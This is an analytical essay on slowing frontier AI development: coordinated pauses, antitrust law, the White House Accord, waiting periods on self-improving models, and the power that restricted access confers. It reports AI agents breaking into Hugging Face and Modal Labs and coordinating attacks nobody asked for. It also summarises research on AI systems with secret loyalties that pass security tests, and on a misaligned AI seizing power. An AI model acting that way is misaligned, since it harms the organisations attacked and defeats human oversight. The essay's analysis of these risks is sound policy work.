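Anthropic is free not to pause, and the pressure on it has grown since the rewrite. It sold shares to the public on 19 November and now also has to manage investors' expectations, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* observed. The delays of 2026 also followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and restraint may be harder to sustain when the public is paying less attention.

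### Whether competition can also spread safety

Amodei argues that competition can improve safety as well as weaken it. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and others copy it to attract the same staff and customers. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a particular practice. Amodei asks those who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down what persuaded them. He writes that after a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

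A small change to the race model shows why this could matter. Suppose a careful company attracts staff and customers who make up for half of the score it loses by taking precautions. Its score becomes *c* − 0.5*s*, and the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/(0.5*e*), twice as high as before. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that is 0.8 instead of 0.4. The argument depends on how large the reward for safety is, and the evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's own account.

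There is better evidence that companies copy published policies. Within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and by March 2026 Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic. Some also added filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks. Karnofsky believes the policy also led Anthropic to build stronger protection against jailbreaks than it otherwise would have, because many departments had to cooperate on it.

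Most of these practices barely reduce a company's lead. Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards as manageable to adopt alone, but doubted that those for later levels would be. A long pause sets a company back much further, and a competitor can take advantage of it instead of pausing too. Companies can also copy weaker commitments. Williams and Freund feared that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would use its February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was describing a wider retreat, including by companies that had once broadly prohibited military work.

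Amodei concedes that the strategy involves "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence over the others but being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its safety standards are still far too low to justify this. He also pointed to Amodei's admission that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If a company in second place can still raise standards, influence over other companies is a weaker reason for it to overtake the first.

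## Attempts by developers and governments to slow down together

A developer that will slow down only if its rivals do too needs an agreement with them. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted one. They called their aim pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more narrowly, as moderating when AI systems above a chosen level of capability appear in one country or worldwide.

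Similar proposals in 2023 had little effect. OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the leading developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year, with an international agency to inspect them. That spring, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every developer to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

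### What an agreement needs

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) summarises the requirements for a workable pause that Anthropic described in a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next generation of models. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

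A coordinated slowdown depends on a shared measure of capability, but neither training compute nor test scores are reliable enough alone. Verifying compliance is even harder, because governments depend on developers' own reports of their training.

An agreement also needs a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating. If cheating is worth *G* to a company and inspectors catch it with probability *d*, the penalty *F* has to satisfy:

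*d* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a developer could gain $1 billion by secretly continuing a training run it had agreed to stop, and inspectors had a one-in-four chance of noticing. The penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to deter it. With a 90% chance of detection, a little over $1.1 billion would be enough. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer that cheats mostly risks its reputation. The other developers could also respond by resuming their own work, but that would end the agreement.

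### What American antitrust law allows

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors (the "rule of reason"), but they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a pact to delay new models looks a lot like such an agreement.

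Safety might not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. An American engineers' association once banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a disaster would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government does not.

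The risk depends on the design of the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has found a way to reduce the danger. Felstead assesses several versions of this scheme and compares them with a legal requirement to stop.

| Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
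|---|---|
| Each developer alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| An auditor that each developer has hired under a separate contract | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The developers, under a formal agreement | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |
| Congress, through a law that binds every frontier developer | Largely none, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

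The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and consequences for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

Competitors have more freedom to share information about security. Since at least April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have exchanged information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The exchange does not require any of them to delay a product. Even so, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working with competitors could draw regulators' attention, and says Anthropic had asked for official guidance on what is allowed.

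The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. The agencies could specify when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. That would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but states and customers could still sue. Only Congress could remove most of the risk, by requiring the pause or exempting it from antitrust law.

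The US president probably cannot simply order a slowdown. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that no American statute mentions frontier training runs or limits on capability. The most likely substitutes are the Defense Production Act and an emergency economic powers law, but the Supreme Court has ruled that the emergency law does not authorise peacetime tariffs. The commenter adds that no president has used either law to slow a technology.

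### The employees' letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack and had also broken into another company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

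A week later, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition discouraged each company from slowing down alone, and that the world had no tools for deliberately slowing frontier development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

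The letter did not ask any company to slow down yet, and nobody promised to. Peter Wildeford of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". OpenAI's response also put off the decision, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. A company considering restraint now knows that senior people at its competitors share the worry, which makes it easier to start talks.

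### Amodei's three steps

Amodei had dismissed earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on attacks nobody had asked for (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to study the models they already had.

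His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

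The first step is meant to make the other two verifiable. Embedded evaluators would examine the training process as well as finished models, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank supervisor has the authority of a regulator, while an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can presumably also withdraw their access. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and had begun working with evaluators by November. Unless the evaluators publish what they find, outsiders can't know whether the company has kept its promises.

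Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the essay on the day it appeared, 12 September. Altman wrote that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman replied that they did not need to wait for one.

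On 18 September four paying subscribers sued all four companies, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down that reduced the value of subscriptions. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also cite the employees' letter as evidence that the coordination began earlier. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and they accept that companies may ask the government for rules or an exemption. The case may be hard to win on the public statements alone, because Altman's firmest promise that day was to admit evaluators, which does not limit anyone's output. The suit could still deter the companies from negotiating anything more specific.

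President Trump also seemed unlikely to help. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check them, appoint an external auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

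The Accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that each company can choose its own auditor and that there is no common method of testing. Two auditors could therefore approve very different levels of safety.

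The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Trump then created a task force to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the FTC. At least one federal antitrust enforcer is therefore close to the discussions, but his involvement does not protect the companies from private lawsuits.

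On 3 December, officials and the six companies set dates for parts of the Accord. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for their controls by 31 December. They committed to put minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by then. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, but they may not learn what the auditor found, because none of the announced milestones involves publishing the results.

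### What the companies released meanwhile

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software developer, points out that Anthropic kept releasing new models before and after the Accord. Google launched four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Steps towards slowing down | New models |
|---|---|---|
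| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | |
| 22 September | | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 29 September | White House Accord | |
| Mid-October to 18 November | | Four Gemini 4 models |
| 9 November | | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposal | |
| 3 December | Dates set for parts of the Accord | |

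ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that The Washington Post also noted in the autumn that OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing advanced models. These releases did not break any promise. Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, and a model released ten days after his essay must have been nearly finished when he wrote it. Slower training would affect releases only some months later. But the releases in these months showed no sign of a slowdown, and Google's rapid launches gave its competitors little reason to wait.

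### Anthropic's delay and the waiting periods

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which outlines five elements of a possible law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He also described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily.

Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training, from November to January, will last longer if the company is not satisfied with its security and alignment by then. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead over a competitor would lose nearly half of it in a six-week delay.

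Outsiders cannot directly check the delay Anthropic reports. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Its share prospectus also discloses a delay, which is indirect evidence because a false statement there carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Embedded evaluators could compare the company's plans with the records of its computing clusters.

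As a second voluntary step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so each new model can speed up work on the next. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

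A simple calculation shows what such a wait does. Suppose the research for a successor would take 120 days with the old model's help and 60 with the new one's. During the wait, the old model can continue the work at its own speed. If the wait lasts *w* days and the new model makes research *s* times as fast, the research takes:

*w* + (120 − *w*)/*s* days

| Wait before using the new model | If it makes research twice as fast | If it makes research ten times as fast |
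|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | 67 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 93 days |

Making each new model wait 90 days before it helps build the next could prevent a runaway acceleration, but a 14-day wait would barely matter while new models speed up research only moderately. A 90-day wait would limit a chain of self-improving models to about four generations a year, however fast the research became, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait. This calculation leaves out training time, and neither wait limits how much more capable each generation can be.

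A company could weaken the rule without openly breaking it by labeling capabilities research as safety research, as it could under a cap on research compute. If the law applied only to much more capable models, as Amodei proposes, the company could also divide a large improvement into several small ones. An evaluator with access to the company's records could notice either tactic, but an outsider would have to rely on the company's word.

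### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It calls for a changing set of limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. It says the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

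The suggested measure is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity is another form of the pretraining loss that Pachocki had proposed as a basis for limits:

perplexity = *e*^loss

Here the loss is the average per token, in natural logarithms. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. But perplexity also depends on the developer's choice of test text and how the model divides text into tokens, so two companies would have to standardise both before comparing their results.

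Pachocki acknowledges this difficulty and accepts that perplexity, like loss, misses some gains made after pre-training, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI has committed to publishing its figures over time, even though they could help competitors. Outsiders can follow the trend but cannot reproduce the figures, which come from OpenAI's internal code.

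Diario TI also lists questions OpenAI leaves open, including where the first limit would be, who would verify it and what would happen to a company that ignored it. The main difference from Amodei's plan is that OpenAI proposes standards shared among developers, while Amodei wants public agencies or licensed testers to have legal power to block training or release. OpenAI's approach could begin sooner, but an agreement among companies to hold back models above a threshold would be the kind that antitrust law treats most harshly. A statute would avoid that problem and could include penalties.

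OpenAI's pause in September shows why it wants shared standards. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models so it could do safety and security work, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It did not know whether other developers were working to comparable standards.

### Seeking China's cooperation while denying it chips

Agreement among American companies would not restrain Chinese ones. During a state visit that Trump hosted in September 2026, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an attack by runaway agents for a deliberate attack by the other. It would not require either country to slow down, and each would still decide what to report.

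On 30 November Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the Compact could have a much wider membership than Amodei's coalition of democracies. The Compact is still a proposal, and shared principles would need exact thresholds and inspections before anyone could tell whether a country was following them.

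China has reason to distrust American plans. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he supports the three chip bills attached to the defence bill. China Daily, a state newspaper quoted by Tom's Hardware, called his plan a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The Toda Peace Institute, which studies peace and disarmament, agrees that coordination among democracies is too narrow. It wants the United Nations to start work on verification, drawing on experience with arms control between hostile states.

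Chip controls may give American developers time for precautions, but they also make an agreement with China harder to reach. If the United States refuses to discuss the controls, it gives up the most obvious thing it could offer China in return for restraint. The controls also make an agreement harder to verify, because Chinese companies have little reason to declare smuggled chips to inspectors. The two countries are probably most likely to agree on subjects where each benefits from the other's care even without trust, such as reporting incidents and preventing biological weapons.

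### Objections and replies

Some critics think pacing would protect the companies that propose it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that established developers can afford many lawyers and would end up writing the rules. He added that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly compares such rules to a drug approval system that brand-name manufacturers design to keep out generics. In August David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences.

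Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The effect on competition also depends on which rule Congress adopts. A waiting period applies mainly to companies at the frontier and gives challengers time to catch up, so it should help challengers more than it hurts them. Large companies can bear the costs of licences, audits and testing more easily than small ones. Exempting less capable models would protect most small developers, but a newcomer that reached the frontier would face the full cost without an established company's revenue.

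Others fear that pacing would give the lead to whoever does not take part. If Anthropic waits and Google does not, Google gains. A law covering every American developer would remove that disadvantage at home, but not against China. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. Repeated waits of 60 to 90 days could use up much more. Amodei replies that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, including the three chip bills, and Mowshowitz accepts this. The reply is convincing for a short delay, but for a long one it depends on the chip controls working or on Chinese developers slowing down as well.

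A third group finds the plans too weak. Mowshowitz doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough to control superintelligence, and thinks Amodei has to assume they will be to justify building it. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic can end its delay whenever it likes. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, and wants a federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed. He also opposes letting companies escape liability for harm just because they followed the law. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act. According to Crowell & Moring, it covers internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, much as the Accord does.

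## The power that restriction gives to those who keep access

Brivael Le Pogam's worry about the officials who would control AI applies to restriction in general. Any restriction leaves some people with access: the developer's staff, the customers it approves, and sometimes the government that approves those customers. If their model is much better than anything other people can get, they have an advantage that may grow for as long as the restriction lasts.

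### How exclusive access becomes power

The most direct gain is cheap skilled labour. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, so a cluster of 20,000 could run about 310 copies of a similar model. If each copy handled 100 tasks at once, each as fast as a person would, the cluster would do as much work as 31,000 people working day and night, or about 130,000 people on a 40-hour week. People still have to check much of what current models produce, so the real gain would be smaller. But no organisation could quietly hire anything like that many engineers or analysts.

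A developer can extend its lead by putting some of this labour into AI research. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5. If a model doubled the speed of research, six weeks of exclusive use would put its developer six weeks further ahead of an equally matched rival, and at ten times the speed the developer would gain just over a year. The federal order bases the timing of its voluntary review on when a model is released to partners, so a developer may have used the model internally for months before officials see it.

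Exclusive access also gives an advantage in cyberattacks. A less scrupulous company or a spy agency could have used a list like Anthropic's, of 827 undisclosed flaws, to break into other people's systems while fixing its own.

Anyone who wants to seize or abuse power has so far needed soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out orders, and those people can refuse, resign or warn others. If AI systems could do most of that work, a small group would need far fewer willing helpers.

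### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider what could happen once AI is more broadly capable than people. They conclude that a very small group, or even one person, could then seize a state, including an established democracy. They identify three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty:** a head of state or military commander replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader.
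- **Secret loyalties:** someone inside an AI company builds systems that pass security tests but secretly serve that person, for example after an army has installed them in its robots.
- **Exclusive access:** a few company executives or officials have sole use of superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack.

Restriction worsens exclusive access almost by definition. It can also make secret loyalties harder to find, because fewer outsiders examine the model. Singular loyalty depends more on how a government staffs its army and ministries than on who else may use the model. But some restrictions reduce the danger, such as strong security around the weights, which makes it harder for a plotter to steal a model or secretly retrain it.

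Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid their models from helping with coups, audit them for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. The White House Accord covers little of this. The internal controls listed in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack systems unintentionally, but not the misuse of a model by the company's own leaders.

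Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on AI systems that can replace most of the people a government relies on. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that having several suppliers lets a state replace one that refuses an abusive request. After Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the government blacklisted it, and by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Having several suppliers does protect a state from one that has hidden a loyalty in its models, but a limit on abuse would have to bind all of them, probably by law.

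A coup might also increase the risk that people lose control of AI. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argued that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

### Who has gained and lost so far

The first organisations to get access to Mythos Preview were nearly all American. That April, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model. Only Germany's was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said he was deeply concerned that companies rather than regulators were deciding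 how to handle the risks.

Diplomacy may have influenced who got access next. According to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*, Anthropic refused EU regulators access, while three Japanese banks reportedly received it after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing does not prove that the meeting led to the banks' access.

When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU had to negotiate with the White House over access to a private company's product. The ban also shut out Australian security agencies and Australians working on AI in the United States. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said the administration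 should not have withheld Mythos from close intelligence partners, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American companies Cisco and Dragos, which secures industrial systems, kept their access to the older Mythos Preview throughout. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not have this continuous access. It began testing Mythos 5 only in September, five months after the first partners got Mythos Preview and about two months before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA could use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's institute reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

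IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* disputes the common European view that the June order was a "kill switch" aimed at allies. Americans lost the models too, and the order probably covered all foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. This is a fair account of the shutdown but a less fair one of how access was restored, because approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back in June while European agencies waited months.

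The immediate economic damage was small. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) points out that the models were so new that probably no European company had built its business on them. A similar cutoff will do more damage once hospitals, banks and factories depend on such a model every day.

Exclusion also gives other countries a reason to build or buy elsewhere. French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, which was already discussing a cybersecurity model with European banks. A proposed EU law on cloud computing and AI aims to stop foreign states from deciding whether Europe has strategically important AI, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026). If these efforts succeed, they will create more frontier developers outside American control, which would weaken the restriction that prompted them.

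In the United States, large companies have had an advantage over small ones because, as Stan reported, the White House left most open-source developers out of its August preview of the review framework. A small developer that cannot read the procedure does not know what evidence to prepare or how long a review might delay its product.

### What Bostrom expected from openness

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considered many of these effects long before they appeared. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, dealt mainly with publishing research and source code. He expected the short-term effects to be mostly good, because free software lets more people use existing methods at little cost. In the longer term, openness might reduce investment, because a company cannot charge for a discovery it has given away. But the company can still profit by selling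 something that goes with the free product, as Alibaba hopes to do by attracting cloud customers with its free Qwen models.

The long-term effects are harder to judge. Bostrom separates a control problem, how to make advanced AI do what its designers intend, from a political problem, how to get those it empowers to use it for the common good. Openness can worsen the control problem by making the race closer, because developers with the same methods differ mainly in computing power and data. A leading developer might then fall behind if it spent six more months making a finished system safe, or if the safe version ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

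A closer race makes it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI, but it also leaves more independent powers that would have to agree on anything important, such as a ban on a new weapon. Bostrom tentatively concluded that these political effects would, on balance, increase existential risk. People who put those alive today ahead of future generations may still prefer openness if it speeds up progress, because almost 1% of the world's population dies each year and advanced AI might save many of them.

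Recent events best support two of his more specific points. He thought openness about what AI can do would help a government see when to take control. Anthropic publicly described Mythos Preview's abilities in April 2026, which prompted the White House to speed up its AI policy. By mid-June the government had forced the company to switch off two models. He also warned that a developer cannot credibly promise to share advanced AI if it can stop being open whenever it likes. OpenAI had openness "built into its brand identity" when he wrote, but later published almost nothing about how it made GPT-4. Alibaba kept its latest flagship model closed after years of open releases.

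The evidence is mixed on whether a close race rules out pausing. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause, but its nearest rivals were other American companies with closed models, so open release was probably not the main cause. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed work in 2026 despite this competition.

Bostrom expected that if everyone shared their methods, hardware would determine who has power, and DeepSeek names compute as its main constraint. But Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fairly little compute, which suggests that secret methods also matter a great deal. That makes a takeover by a small group more plausible, because Bostrom thought one company was more likely to make a decisive discovery than to control most of the world's chips.

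### Whether wider access is safer

The usual answer to concentrated power is to spread it. When Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, he argued that the best protection was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom replied that some future technology may be easy to attack with and very hard to defend against. The more people who have it independently, the more likely one of them is to use it, whether through malice, blackmail or accident.

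The size of each danger depends on the number of holders. Suppose, using invented figures, that holders act independently and that each has a 1% chance per year of causing mass harm with an AI system. Each also has a 10% chance of being willing to join a plot to seize power, and the plot succeeds only if every holder joins.

| Holders | Chance of mass harm in a year | Chance that all would join a plot |
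|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | almost zero |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost zero |

Going from one holder to three removes nearly all the risk of a successful plot and adds two percentage points to the risk of mass harm. Adding more holders after that mainly raises the risk of mass harm. This favours giving the most dangerous abilities to a few independent holders rather than to one or to everyone.

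The result depends heavily on whether the holders are independent. If all three followed the same government half the time, the chance that they would all join a plot would be about 5% instead of 0.1%. In June 2026 the US government cut off Anthropic's two strongest models and restricted OpenAI's newest one within two weeks, so counting American developers overstates how many independent holders there are. A holder that refuses to join must also be able to stop the others, which takes a comparable model and some legal or practical means of acting.

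Nobody has measured the risk of a power grab well enough to weigh it against the risk of misuse. Commey's model of AI release includes a term for losses such as political capture under controlled access, but sets it to zero in the baseline. Anyone using the model to defend restriction would need to check how much a higher value changes the result.

A developer can share much of a model's usefulness without sharing its most dangerous abilities, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. This spreads the gains in labour and research, but customers keep them only while the host is willing and allowed to serve them. An open-weight model gives more lasting protection against a cutoff, even if it is some months behind.

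### Making restriction accountable

Several designs would keep dangerous abilities restricted while limiting the power of those who control access.

| Design | What it would require | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Published eligibility rules | Clear criteria, numbers of approvals and refusals, and a reason for each refusal | Dishonest applicants can tailor their claims |
| Several independent holders | Separate owners, ideally in more than one country, each with strong security | Each copy of the weights is another target |
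| Access for courts, legislatures and auditors | A legal right to test models, secure facilities and technical staff | More people who could leak or misuse a model |
| Time limits | An expiry date, with fresh evidence for any renewal | Some dangers may not fade with time |
| Appeal | A written decision, a deadline and judges who can see secret evidence | A dangerous model might stay available during the case |

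Published rules would be the easiest to introduce. Anthropic already publishes the terms of its October access programme, but not whom it rejects. Amodei has proposed letting officials block a model only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, or automated research that speeds up those dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that the June order was about cybersecurity, so this list of reasons alone would not have prevented it. Officials would also have to show how serious the danger was.

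Independent holders would be safer with separately developed models than with copies of the same model. If five organisations held copies of the same weights, and each had a 2% chance per year of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be almost 10%. Giving the organisations accounts on one hosted model avoids that risk, but the host could cut them all off at once.

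Legislatures and auditors have little access now. In May, Anthropic declined to meet with members of the European Parliament and ENISA about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission expected to secure access, if needed, once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. ENISA got Mythos a month after the powers were due, though the Commission credited cooperation with Anthropic. Legal rights are of little use without somewhere to run the tests, and the EU plans to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026. In the United States, the FTC has opened an investigation, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents from AI companies. This could give officials inside information without relying on auditors the companies choose.

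The time limit on a restriction should reflect how long the restriction can work. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Once open models catch up, a restriction on cyber abilities mostly keeps out people who follow the rules. It could therefore expire after about six months unless officials showed that no comparable model was available elsewhere. Expiry could mean wider hosted access without publishing the weights. Help with biological weapons may stay dangerous for much longer, so renewing a restriction on it should be easier to justify.

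Appeals have to be quick to be useful. Harris and Cho describe two lawsuits that Anthropic filed on 9 March 2026 over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. In one, a judge temporarily blocked the government's actions after 17 days and ruled for the company after 171. In the other, an appeals court upheld a separate designation after 200 days, which still lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's products from its systems. The June export controls lasted 18 days, so only a temporary ruling could have come in time. A company or foreign agency that Anthropic turns down has an even weaker remedy, because it can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic.
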